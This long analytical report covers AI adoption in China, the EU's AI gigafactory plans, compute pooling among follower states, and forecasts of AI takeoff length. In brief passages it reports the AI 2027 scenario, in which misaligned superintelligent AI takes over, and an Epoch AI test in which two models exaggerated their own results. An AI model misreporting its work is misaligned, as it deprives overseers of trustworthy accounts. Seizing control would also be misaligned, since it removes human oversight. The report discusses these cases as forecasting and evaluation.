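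Even if all 112 users worked at institutions that had installed DeepSeek, fewer than half of the staff there had used it for this purpose. The survey recruited volunteers through professional networks and online platforms, which probably attracted people interested in AI, so the true share could be lower. But doctors may have used DeepSeek for other tasks that the survey did not measure.

Police forces mostly used DeepSeek to draft documents and for other basic tasks, according to Cheung and Lau. By October 2025 the central government also had doubts about the rush. In its *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), the Cyberspace Administration of China still encouraged government offices to use AI, but it warned them against adopting models indiscriminately and urged lower levels of government to share the systems of those above them.

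Use of AI in China kept growing in 2026 as many people took up OpenClaw, an agent program written by an Austrian developer. Fortune (2026) describes a student in Macao who had AI build a company website in ten minutes for less than 5 yuan (70 cents). The student could do this without the permission that a hospital department usually needs to use AI.

### Why installing is quick and integrating is slow

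Suppose a hospital wants R1 to draft the summary that each patient takes home. Engineers can load the model onto a server in days, but it still can't read the patients' records, because these sit in separate systems that different departments bought at different times. Vendors told Zhao that this was a serious problem in Chinese hospitals, and that smaller hospitals' computer systems were often too old to connect. In large hospitals, one machine might not serve enough people at once, a problem Moonshot has on a larger scale with Kimi K3.

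The hospital must also decide which records the model may read, where to store its answers and who may see them, and then test the system. One salesperson told Zhao that reliability testing took more than a month for early customers, but one or two weeks with some practice. Vendors typically announced that a machine worked with an application about a month before it actually did.

Practice does less to speed up the remaining steps. Managers have to settle who checks each summary and who is responsible for an error. Doctors have to learn which mistakes the model tends to make, which they can do only by using it on real cases for a while. Until they trust it, they will check everything, which may take as long as writing the summary themselves. Shenzhen's government told residents that a professional team would remain available around the clock alongside its AI. This was prudent, but a city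 that keeps all its old staff and procedures saves little. The hospital gains most when it reorganizes the ward around the new system, and it can't safely do that until the earlier steps have gone well.

### Forty-five years of electric motors

AI is too new to show how long such a reorganization takes across an economy, but economic historians often compare it with the electrification of American factories. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine 1983) shows that steam still provided about 80 percent of the power for factory machinery around 1900. Electric motors provided just over half in 1919 and nearly 80 percent in 1929, about 45 years after a factory first used one.

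The economic historian Paul David attributed much of the delay to the factories themselves. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, describe two ways of using electric motors:

- **Group drive:** Each motor turned a shaft that drove a group of machines through belts. Owners could add motors to an existing factory and leave its layout alone.
- **Unit drive:** Each machine had its own motor. Without heavy overhead shafts, builders could put up lighter, single-story factories and arrange machines in the order of the work. One section could stop for changes while the rest kept running.

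Unit drive brought much larger gains, but it often required a new factory, and owners would not scrap old ones that still worked. Electricity was also expensive until about 1914–17, when regional utilities' rates fell substantially in real terms. Once companies built new plants in the 1920s, manufacturing productivity rose by more than 5 percent a year, after three decades of growth below 1 percent. Electricity was only part of the cause. Wages had also risen sharply after mass immigration ended, which gave employers a reason to use labor better.

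An office that adds a chatbot to its old procedures resembles a factory with group drive. The comparison probably overstates how long integrating AI will take, because an office can change its procedures without putting up a new building, and AI can write much of the software that connects it to existing records. Integration could therefore take years rather than decades, which would still be much longer than the few weeks Anthropic needed to start using Colossus 1.

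### Ding's argument about national power

Ding had argued before R1 that this slow stage determines which countries rise. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he claims that a country gains most from a general-purpose technology, one with uses across most industries, by spreading it through its whole economy, whether or not it invented the technology. Germany made famous breakthroughs in chemistry in the late 19th century, but the United States spread machine tools and basic chemical processes across more industries and became more productive. Japan led in consumer electronics in the 1980s, but American companies adopted computers more widely.

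Ding (2023), in *China’s Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies*, told a congressional commission that China had a "diffusion deficit". He divided the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index into those that measure invention and those that measure the ability to spread new technology, then averaged each country's world rankings:

| | China | United States |
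|---|---|---|
| Invention | 13.8 | 11.9 |
| Diffusion | 47.2 | 26.9 |

Chinese businesses had also been slow to adopt cloud computing, industrial software and robots. Only 29 Chinese universities employed a researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, compared with 159 in the United States. These figures all predate ChatGPT. Averaging rankings also gives trivial indicators as much weight as important ones.

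Others think China is strong at this stage. Kong and Li (2026), in *From “Digital Foundations” to “AI Everywhere”*, call the application of AI the country's strongest area, citing robotaxis, factory inspection and medical imaging. They also cite an August 2025 government plan for smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70 percent "penetration" by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. Robotaxis and factory inspection are better evidence than the targets, which officials could meet as superficially as some of them adopted DeepSeek.

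*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) argues that wide adoption of open models leads to improvements that attract still more users. By March 2026, developers had published more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. This is strong evidence of interest among developers around the world, but it does not measure how far Chinese hospitals or factories have changed their work.

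*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) raises broader objections. Daniel Drezner argues that if a technology takes decades to spread, Ding's theory gives politicians little they can act on. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether AI might differ from earlier technologies because it replaces workers quickly and could drive its own spread. If AI agents could connect a hospital's records, test the system and do the work, the hospital would need far less retraining, though it would still have to decide whether to trust the agents.

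The events of 2025 support Ding's view on the depth of adoption. They also show that Chinese institutions will try a new technology very quickly when the party wants them to, which one would not expect from his rankings.

American companies have not clearly done better. Four years after ChatGPT appeared, a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, the share of companies reporting any effect from AI on operating profit was flat at 37 percent. The United States leads in models, but it too has a great deal of latent power in organizations that don't yet use them well.

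Ding's theory is about economic growth over decades, and he told the commission that it applies less to military power. A follower trying to restrain a leader during a takeoff would need only a few organizations to use AI well, such as its AI laboratories, cyber defenders and weapons makers, rather than its whole economy. China's laboratories already do, but its military's use of DeepSeek was still at an early stage in October 2025, and some of the military's own analysts doubted that the models were reliable enough for combat.

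### Whether an emergency would speed things up

In spring 2020, when the pandemic closed offices and clinics, many employers moved to remote work and many doctors to video appointments within weeks. Most people already had the computers, phones and internet connections they needed, and governments and insurers relaxed rules that had restricted telemedicine. The work changed little, since doctors ask much the same questions by video as in person. An emergency could similarly remove delays in approving AI systems, but it would help less in a hospital with disorganized records or staff who had never used a model.

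Emergencies can also show how hard it is to remove a system that people rely on. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* recounts a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over using AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk while American forces were still using its Claude model to support operations in Iran. A follower that built its ministries around a leader's model would be more exposed, because the leader could choose when to cut off access. Chinese hospitals that run R1 on their own servers do not face that risk.

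## Europe's AI gigafactories and plans to pool compute among followers

European governments also want AI that no foreign company can switch off. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a plan for "gigafactories", very large AI data centers that companies would build with public support. Twenty-two months later the EU had not chosen any builders. Even at full size, the planned sites would add too little compute to match a leading American developer, so several researchers have proposed wider coalitions.

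### Twenty-two months of preparation

The plan began as part of InvestAI, a program that aimed to raise €20 billion for up to five gigafactories, according to Digital Watch's *EU partners with EIB to support AI gigafactories*. In June 2025 the Commission received 76 nonbinding expressions of interest. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that Stargate Abilene received its first chips the same month. The two projects have since moved further apart:

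| Date | EU gigafactories | Abilene |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Announced | Under construction |
| June 2025 | 76 expressions of interest | First chips arrive |
| December 2025 | Formal call in preparation | 255,000 H100e |
| May 2026 | Formal call still in preparation | 509,000 H100e |
| November 2026 | Bidding extended | About 1 million H100e |

The comparison is a little unfair, because Abilene's builder already had a site with a substation when the Commission announced its plan. The EU also had to change the law in January 2026 before its supercomputing body, EuroHPC JU, could support gigafactories.

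EuroHPC JU invited bids on July 30, 2026, for up to seven sites, with a deadline of November 12. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported in October that no bids had arrived and that the deadline had moved to December 3. Bidders for large contracts often wait until the last days, so the lack of bids three weeks before the original deadline is weak evidence of low interest. The deadlines have since been extended again. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026) reported that bids for the large sites are now due on December 30, to give consortia more time to prepare. Bids for the medium-sized sites are due on February 4, 2027, because some governments had not finished their budget procedures, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*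 (2026).

Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain are backing the largest sites, of which the EU plans only three (Haeck, *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers*, 2026). Spain's consortium includes the national and Catalan governments, Banco Santander, Telefónica and the AI company Multiverse Computing. Portugal has offered up to €200 million for computing time at Sines, on its Atlantic coast. The head of the Luso-German Chamber of Commerce said German investors were watching the project but worried about bureaucracy (The Portugal Brief, *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid*, 2026).

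EuroHPC JU expects to select the winners in early 2027 and the sites to start operating within 18 months, by about mid-2028 (*The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026). That would be fast, since a large data center typically takes 24 months in the United States and 42 in Germany. Even on this schedule, the EU will have spent longer deciding what to build (about two years) than building it (a year and a half), and other coalitions of governments could face the same delay.

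### What the money would buy

EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) set minimum sizes for four medium and three large gigafactories, each built in two phases:

- First phase: (4 × 25,000) + (3 × 40,000) = 220,000 H100e
- Full size: (4 × 75,000) + (3 × 100,000) = 600,000 H100e

In their first phase, the seven sites together would have less computing power than Colossus 1. At full size, they would have about 60 percent of what Abilene had in November 2026. By the start of 2028, before any gigafactory is due to open, American companies plan to have a single site with computing power equivalent to about 3.7 million H100 chips.

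Consortia are allowed to build more than these minimums, though they would get no extra EU money for it. They probably will build more, because the whole program is supposed to attract about €30 billion, or €50,000 for each H100e of the full-size minimum. Colossus 1 cost about $47,000 per H100e with chips from 2024 and early 2025, and newer chips provide more computing power for the same money.

Most of the €30 billion is uncertain. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the EU has committed €1 billion from its current budget, while another €4 billion depends on the next one, which starts in 2028. National governments have to match both amounts, and private investors are expected to provide the other €20 billion. The EU will contribute only by buying computing time once a site is running, up to 17 percent of the cost of the computing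 equipment, so companies have to finance the buildings and chips first. American aircraft makers refused a similar risk in 1940, and the US government eventually paid for most of the new plants.

Private projects could add more compute than the gigafactories. Epoch AI's 2025 list of planned clusters includes a one-gigawatt campus in France with roughly 1.3 million H100e by 2028, more than twice the gigafactories' combined minimum. But such projects often end up smaller or later than planned, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect France's gigawatt-scale projects to match, at best, what the industry's leaders built years earlier.

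### Who would control the gigafactories

A company controlled by Europeans must lead each consortium, and qualified staff inside the EU must run its critical systems. A public board would have to approve changes of ownership and would monitor who uses the site. Foreign cloud companies can still rent large blocks of capacity as "anchor customers" and run those blocks themselves, mostly outside the sovereignty rules. Open Future observes that the customers with enough demand to make a site profitable will probably include the American companies whose dominance the program is meant to reduce.

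German AI associations had anticipated this problem. In March 2026, KI Bundesverband (2026) asked EuroHPC JU to reject any consortium dominated by a non-European cloud company. The rule on European leadership partly meets that request, but a site with a European operator can still depend on one American customer for most of its income.

The chips will be American too. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to give consortia access to hardware, and bidders are encouraged, but not required, to consider European chips for the second phase. If the US government stopped deliveries, the installed chips would keep working, but the sites could not grow.

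The contracts would also be of limited use in an emergency. If a government needed a large undivided block of chips to train a model, the operator would have to make its best efforts to provide one, by mutual agreement. That is reasonable for a commercial service, but a government that wanted a whole site during a takeoff would need emergency powers, and using them would put it in conflict with the site's other customers.

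### How much compute a coalition could pool

Europe has little compute to pool now. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that its major publicly reported AI data centers appear to have less computing power combined than one site Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. The largest site anywhere in May 2026 had about 760,000 H100e, so the European total was presumably lower. Stan (2026) reported in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* that seven sites with 100,000 chips each would more than double the EU's AI compute, which implies that the EU now has less than 700,000 H100e.

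Other potential members don't have much either. Australia and South Korea have no major AI clusters known to be operating, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. National shares give a rough upper limit for everyone. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that since 2022 about 72 percent of AI compute has gone to the United States and 10 percent to China, which leaves 18 percent for all other countries. About 16 million H100e were running worldwide at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's main estimate:

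16 million × 0.18 ≈ 2.9 million H100e

That total is about 1.7 times what OpenAI was using at the time. No coalition would get all of it, because it includes the Gulf states, Malaysia, Singapore and many others. If the EU has 0.7 million H100e, and Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, India and Australia together have half of the remaining 2.2 million, the coalition would have 1.8 million, about as much as OpenAI. If its governments could redirect half of that, they would have 0.9 million, a little less than Meta's AI laboratory was using. Both halves are guesses, and a better estimate would require Epoch AI's shares for individual countries.

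These shares are not hopeless by the standards of international politics. Together, all the countries other than the United States and China have about a quarter as much compute as the United States, which is close to the median great power's share of the leader's GDP in Lind's data. Adding China would bring the followers to 39 percent, not far below the Soviet Union's peak share. But the Soviet Union controlled its own economy, while many of the chips in Europe and Asia belong to American companies.

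### Three designs for a coalition

Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose a compute coalition, a loose network of democracies led by the United States but without a central authority. Companies would still own the data centers but would build more of them in allied countries such as Canada, which has hydroelectric power, and Australia, which has plenty of sun. Members would approve one another's projects faster, invest together in critical minerals and share safety research.

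This coalition could balance China but not the United States, which would be its leading member. Its main value to the other members might be leverage. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare countries that host AI data centers to oil exporters, and argue that hosts with even a single-digit percentage of the world's compute could do real harm if they could credibly threaten to take it offline. The threat would be most useful while chips were scarce. Carrying it out would also cut off the host's own hospitals and companies, and an American developer could move its most important work to the United States during a takeoff.

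A coalition of middle powers would leave out the United States. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, has called for middle powers to work together, and France and the United Arab Emirates are pursuing a joint data center venture worth over $30 billion. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), whose authors include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, proposes that middle powers develop advanced AI together. Phillips-Robins and colleagues doubt that coalitions without the United States would have the necessary scale.

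Supporters often cite Airbus, the European aircraft maker, as a model for such a consortium. French and German companies founded it in 1970, and the partners divided the manufacturing, with the British making wings and the Germans much of the fuselage. It eventually succeeded, but it did not deliver more airliners in a year than Boeing until 2003.

The third idea, a "CERN for AI", would copy the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. CERN's member states own it by treaty. They contribute according to national income but have one vote each in its council, which keeps a large member from taking control. Twelve countries signed its founding convention in 1953, and its first accelerator started in 1957. *Building CERN for AI* (2025), from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, estimates that an AI version would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years. Anthropic is paying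 SpaceX more than that over three years to rent one data center and part of another.

| Proposal | Owners | Hosts | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU gigafactories | Consortia led by European-controlled companies | EU members | The consortium, with a public board |
| Carnegie's compute coalition | Mostly American companies | The United States and its allies | Each company, under its host's laws |
| Middle-power consortium | Member governments and their companies | Members | A joint board |
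| CERN for AI | Member states | One main site or several | A council of members |

No middle-power consortium exists, so its row in the table describes a likely arrangement. CERN's model would also be difficult to apply to AI, because particle physicists publish their results and nobody sells what they discover. An AI laboratory that published everything would help the leader as much as its own members. If it kept secrets, it would have to decide which members' companies could use its models.

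### Training one model at several sites

A coalition's chips would be scattered across many countries. Serving users from scattered sites is fairly easy, but training a model across them requires the sites to keep combining their work. DiLoCo, a method that researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023, lets them do this less often. Each site trains its own copy of the model for several hundred steps, then the sites average their changes and all continue from the result.

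The savings are large. Take again the example of two cities that send 2,000 gigabytes at each exchange and calculate for 20 seconds per step. Over a modest link of 1 gigabyte per second, an exchange takes 2,000 seconds:

- Exchange after every step: 2,000 ÷ (2,000 + 20) ≈ 99 percent of the time spent waiting
- Exchange after every 500 steps: 2,000 ÷ (2,000 + 10,000) ≈ 17 percent

However, the copies drift apart between exchanges, which can make the final model slightly worse. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles and colleagues, 2025) tested models of up to 10 billion parameters and found that this loss of quality shrank as models grew. The result is encouraging but not conclusive, because frontier models are far larger.

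Google has trained frontier models across sites with conventional methods. Its technical report on Gemini 2.5 (2025) described a run spread over several data centers in which the chips were calculating about 93 percent of the time. But Google owns all the sites, the chips and the network between them. At the other extreme, in 2026 the Covenant-72B project trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens, using volunteers' chips and ordinary internet connections. A standard rule of thumb gives the computation required:

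6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ operations

That is around a fortieth of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used for GPT-4, released in 2023. A coalition of governments would fall between these cases. It could lease fast fiber links, but its sites would probably have several generations of chips and different operators. With similar caution, the gigafactory rules let a consortium spread its chips over several countries but require at least one site to have 75,000 H100e.

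### Obstacles between companies

Companies would also have to share compute with their rivals. EU competition law forbids agreements that restrict competition, but it exempts joint research when the partners' combined market share is no more than 25 percent. Small European developers could probably use that exemption. A pool that included the largest cloud companies would need a separate justification, which could take lawyers months.

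Trade secrets are harder to deal with. A developer that trains on a partner's chips has to load its code, data and weights onto machines the partner's staff can access. Encryption and secure chips reduce the risk, but a company whose main asset is its model weights might still refuse. The easiest solution is for one company to do the training and the others to contribute chips, but then the others have to trust it to share the model.

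The pool is also exposed to American law. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American courts can order a US-based cloud company to hand over data it stores abroad. EuroHPC JU's rules on data and staff are meant to prevent this, but they do not fully cover the capacity that American anchor customers run for themselves.

### Why balancing coalitions form late

Even if a pool is technically possible, each government may prefer others to pay for it. Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser explained why in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966). If an alliance deters an enemy, every member is safer whether or not it contributed much. For example, restraining an AI leader might require a €10 billion data center and be worth €3 billion to each of five countries. Together they would gain €15 billion, but none would build it alone. Olson and Zeckhauser found that large NATO members spent a disproportionately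 large share of their income on defense.

Compute is only partly a shared good. The host country gets jobs, tax revenue and first use of the chips, which is why five governments are backing bids for three large gigafactories. These private benefits reduce free riding, but they also push a coalition to spread its sites among its members. The EU expects its seven gigafactories to be in at least seven countries, although one site with all 600,000 H100e would be better for training.

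Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder described a related problem in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (1990). When several states face the same threat, each may "pass the buck" by leaving the fighting to the others, as Britain, France and the Soviet Union did with Germany in the 1930s. Christensen and Snyder argue that states do this when they think defense is easy, because they expect the front-line state to hold out and give them time. When they think attack is easy, they cling to their allies and can be dragged into war, as in 1914. By this logic, governments that expect AI to advance gradually would tend to wait for someone else to confront the leader, while those that expect a short takeoff would join together sooner but might also follow a reckless ally.

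By the time the threat is obvious, followers may think resistance is pointless. In *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999), William Wohlforth argued that the American lead after the Cold War was too large for any coalition to match. A state that tried would sacrifice a great deal and anger Washington, and its neighbors would often fear it more than they feared the distant United States. The argument applies well to compute. South Korea and Japan are unlikely to pool chips with China against an American company, and without China the followers have only a quarter as much compute as the United States.

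Other realists expected balancing to return. Christopher Layne predicted in *The Unipolar Illusion* (1993) that new great powers would emerge by about 2010. Kenneth Waltz agreed that a balance would form but did not think theory could be used to predict when. China's rise has proved them right to a considerable extent, though China has balanced mostly by building up its own strength, with few allies. This took about two decades, which would be much too slow to restrain an AI leader in a takeoff.

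Robert Pape's *Soft Balancing against the United States* (2005) describes a quicker approach, in which states that cannot match a leader's forces obstruct it instead. Turkey did this in 2003 when its parliament refused to let American troops invade Iraq from Turkish territory, though the invasion went ahead anyway. Stephen Brooks and Wohlforth replied that most such cases are ordinary bargaining. In AI, followers could obstruct more effectively. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korea has the two largest memory makers. If they withheld supplies together, the leader's growth would slow within months. But the leader would keep the chips it had already installed, and both countries depend on the United States for their defense.

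The gigafactories' two years of preparation may also be a poor guide to how governments would act in a crisis. In July 2020, less than five months after Italy's first national lockdown, EU leaders agreed on a €750 billion recovery fund financed by shared borrowing, which several of them had long opposed. The first payments followed in August 2021. But every government could see the pandemic, and a takeoff could begin inside one company's data centers before other governments knew about it.

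## How long a takeoff might last and how much warning followers would get

The AI Futures Project now expects AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027, before Europe's gigafactories are due to start operating around mid-2028. Its estimates of how long a takeoff would last range from months to more than a decade. If the short estimates are right, followers would have time to rent chips, and perhaps to assemble a team, but not to build a typical data center.

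### China's mobilization in "AI 2027"

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario that follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company, through a takeoff. By early 2026, OpenBrain's AI has made the company's progress on algorithms 50 percent faster. China holds about 12 percent of the world's AI compute, some of it smuggled, and its leading company, DeepCent, trails OpenBrain by about six months.

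In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China's leader decides in mid-2026 to nationalize AI research. Companies share ideas at first and model weights by the end of the year, and within a year the best researchers have merged into one group under DeepCent. The group soon has almost half of China's compute, or about 6 percent of the world's. New chips go to a huge data center beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant. In a shorter version of the scenario, that site has 10 percent of the world's AI compute, about as much as one top American laboratory.

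In *AI 2027*, pooling does not close the gap, so China steals the weights of OpenBrain's best model in early 2027. OpenBrain's AI can replace its programmers by March 2027 and later speeds up its research tenfold. By the end of the year, AI has become superintelligent and does not share its makers' goals. In one ending, AI takes over. In the other, the US government pools American companies' compute for OpenBrain, which slows down long enough to build safer systems.

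China's mobilization does not restrain OpenBrain in either ending. It mostly adds pressure to keep going, because American officials are reluctant to slow down with a rival two months behind.

The scenario is fictional and proves nothing, but its picture of China in 2026 has been fairly accurate on compute. China has about 10 percent of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's customs data. The politics have moved more slowly than it predicted. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba still compete, and the state's computing grid is a draft plan for 2028.

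### How the forecasts have changed

Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AI of this kind, and that their median dates were somewhat later. Those dates moved much later in December 2025, when AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, mainly because it assumed a smaller speedup from partly automated research. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, had a median of mid-2032.

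The forecast dates have since moved closer again. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected AI to make human AI researchers unnecessary in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028.

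These dates are for when AI reaches a milestone, and the length of a takeoff is a separate estimate. The 18-month figure comes from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) and covers the time from an automated coder to an AI that beats top experts at almost every mental task. The group chose it as an example and was highly uncertain about how fast a takeoff would be.

The group's published forecasts are much wider. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) reports that their medians for the same stretch range from 9 to 18 months, but their 90th percentiles range from 3.6 to 15.5 years. Each forecast therefore leaves a one-in-ten chance that the takeoff lasts at least 3.6 years, and the widest leaves the same chance that it lasts at least 15.5.

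| Estimate | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | AI better than the best programmers | Superintelligence | About 9 months |
| AI Futures Project's example | Automated coder | AI better than top experts | 18 months |
| AI Futures Project's forecasts | Automated coder | AI better than top experts | Medians of 9 to 18 months |
| Lifland, December 2025 | Automated coder | Superintelligence | 30 percent chance of under 1 year, 60 percent of under 3 |

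Such models are sensitive to guesses about their inputs. In February 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published a critique titled *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. It noted that changing one hard-to-measure parameter could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

Governments could also deliberately prolong a takeoff. *AI 2040*, a scenario that lays out the AI Futures Project's recommended plan, has the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, told Axios that development should take perhaps a decade "as opposed to just a single year". A decade would give followers enough time to build chip factories.

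### How fast software alone could improve

A short takeoff would have to come mainly from software, because adding large numbers of chips takes years. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a British research group, estimated how much software alone could speed up AI progress. They gave about a 60 percent chance that fully automating AI research would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten.

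Their answer depends heavily on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Suppose that AI doubles the speed of research in six months. The next doubling could come sooner, because the AI is now a better researcher, or later, because the easy discoveries are gone. Five doublings make research 32 times as fast, and the time they take varies a great deal:

| Each doubling takes | Time for five doublings |
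|---|---|
| 0.7 times as long as the last | 17 months |
| As long as the last | 30 months |
| 1.2 times as long as the last | 45 months |

The six-month figure is hypothetical, but the ratios come from the AI Futures Project. The model behind *AI 2027* used about 0.7. The December 2025 model used 1.2 in its median case, although doublings sped up in 38 percent of its simulations. These ratios cover only improvements in AI's judgment about which research to pursue, so new chips would shorten the times.

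The main objection is that AI researchers have to test their ideas, and tests take compute. A million more agents would not help much if they all had to wait for the same chips. Economists describe this with a formula in which ρ measures how well one input can replace another:

speed = (0.5 × compute^ρ + 0.5 × labor^ρ)^(1 ÷ ρ)

If compute stays at 1 and labor becomes unlimited, a negative ρ sets a ceiling on the speed of research:

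- ρ = −1: twice the original speed
- ρ = −0.5: 4 times
- ρ = −0.2: 32 times

The equal weights are only an illustration, but the value of ρ matters more than the number of agents. Nobody knows what ρ is for AI research. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate it from data on four leading developers. One method implied that labor could easily replace compute, but when they accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, the results implied that it could hardly do so at all.

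Davidson replied that researchers can run smaller experiments and choose them better. Recent experience gives this some support. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms had accounted for most of the recent growth in capability. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's public model of late 2025 used at least ten times as many. But Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so companies may be using the chips they save on final training runs for experiments.

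A compute bottleneck would slow the leader and give followers longer to mobilize. It would also make every chip they added more valuable.

### What a follower could finish in time

Suppose a follower needs three months to notice a takeoff and decide to act. Using mobilization times from the earlier cases, the table shows how long the follower's new capacity would be working before the takeoff ended.

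| Step (time needed) | 9-month takeoff | 18-month takeoff | 36-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take over a large data center (4 months) | 2 months | 11 months | 29 months |
| Hire a team and release a model (10 months) | Too late | 5 months | 23 months |
| Build a typical American data center (24 months) | Too late | Too late | 9 months |

A follower that scales up before the takeoff ends may still have little influence. If progress speeds up throughout the takeoff, the leader gains most in the last months, so a follower that opened a data center then would face a far stronger rival than it had planned for.

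In a takeoff of nine months, a follower would have to rely almost entirely on power it had already mobilized. Money, and sites with electricity but no chips, would help little, so a takeoff this short would favor Google and Meta over China or the European Union. In a takeoff of three years or more, latent power would begin to matter.

Starting construction now is still worthwhile, because the forecasts could easily be wrong. A typical data center begun in December 2026 would open in December 2028, a year too late for the AI Futures Project's latest forecast but well before the dates it gave a year ago.

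### Signs of acceleration in late 2026

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate for METR that the length of task AI can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. They measure length by the time a skilled person would need, and count a model as able to do a task if it succeeds half the time. The figure was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours. At the same pace, they would reach a working month of 160 hours by about August 2027:

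log₂(160 ÷ 27) × 3.6 ≈ 9 months

The tasks are mostly software problems, and the 27-hour figure applies to tasks whose answers METR can check. A company could not hand over its research to a model that failed half the time unless it could easily tell the failures from the successes.

METR also placed staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

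METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. A simple calculation then gives the speed-up due to AI:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

Lifland and colleagues also use 1.7, which they note is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They add that even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance of reaching it by November. This was the main reason they moved their dates to 2027. The change depends heavily on one uncertain estimate for one company, but METR had unusually good access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

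OpenAI's figures also show rapid improvement on shorter tasks. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), the company estimated that its agents completed 46 percent of research tasks of two to four hours without help in October, up from 23 percent in March. The rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs but only 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. Researchers chose which tasks to hand over, so the average is weak evidence of how well agents would do the tasks researchers kept for themselves.

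Some of that work may be coming up with good ideas. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, despite thousands of dollars of experiments, and both exaggerated their results. The test covered only one problem, and both developers have since released better models. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that models that succeed at assigned tasks will soon have the judgment that a very fast takeoff requires.

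Forecasters disagree about what to conclude. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many are skeptical. But Paul Christiano, who wrote one of the best-known arguments for a slow takeoff, now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months.

### When followers would know

METR's November report is a warning, and any government could have started mobilizing the day it appeared. Followers may not get as clear or as early a warning next time.

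Leaders use new models internally before they release them. Kokotajlo and colleagues point to DeepSeek's R1, which matched OpenAI's o1 about a month after o1's release. OpenAI had probably had a model of similar ability for some months by then. If a follower watches only public models, each month the leader waits to release one delays the follower's mobilization by a month.

Outside reviews also take time. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models as of July 15 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. That delay of nearly four months would use up a fifth of an 18-month takeoff.

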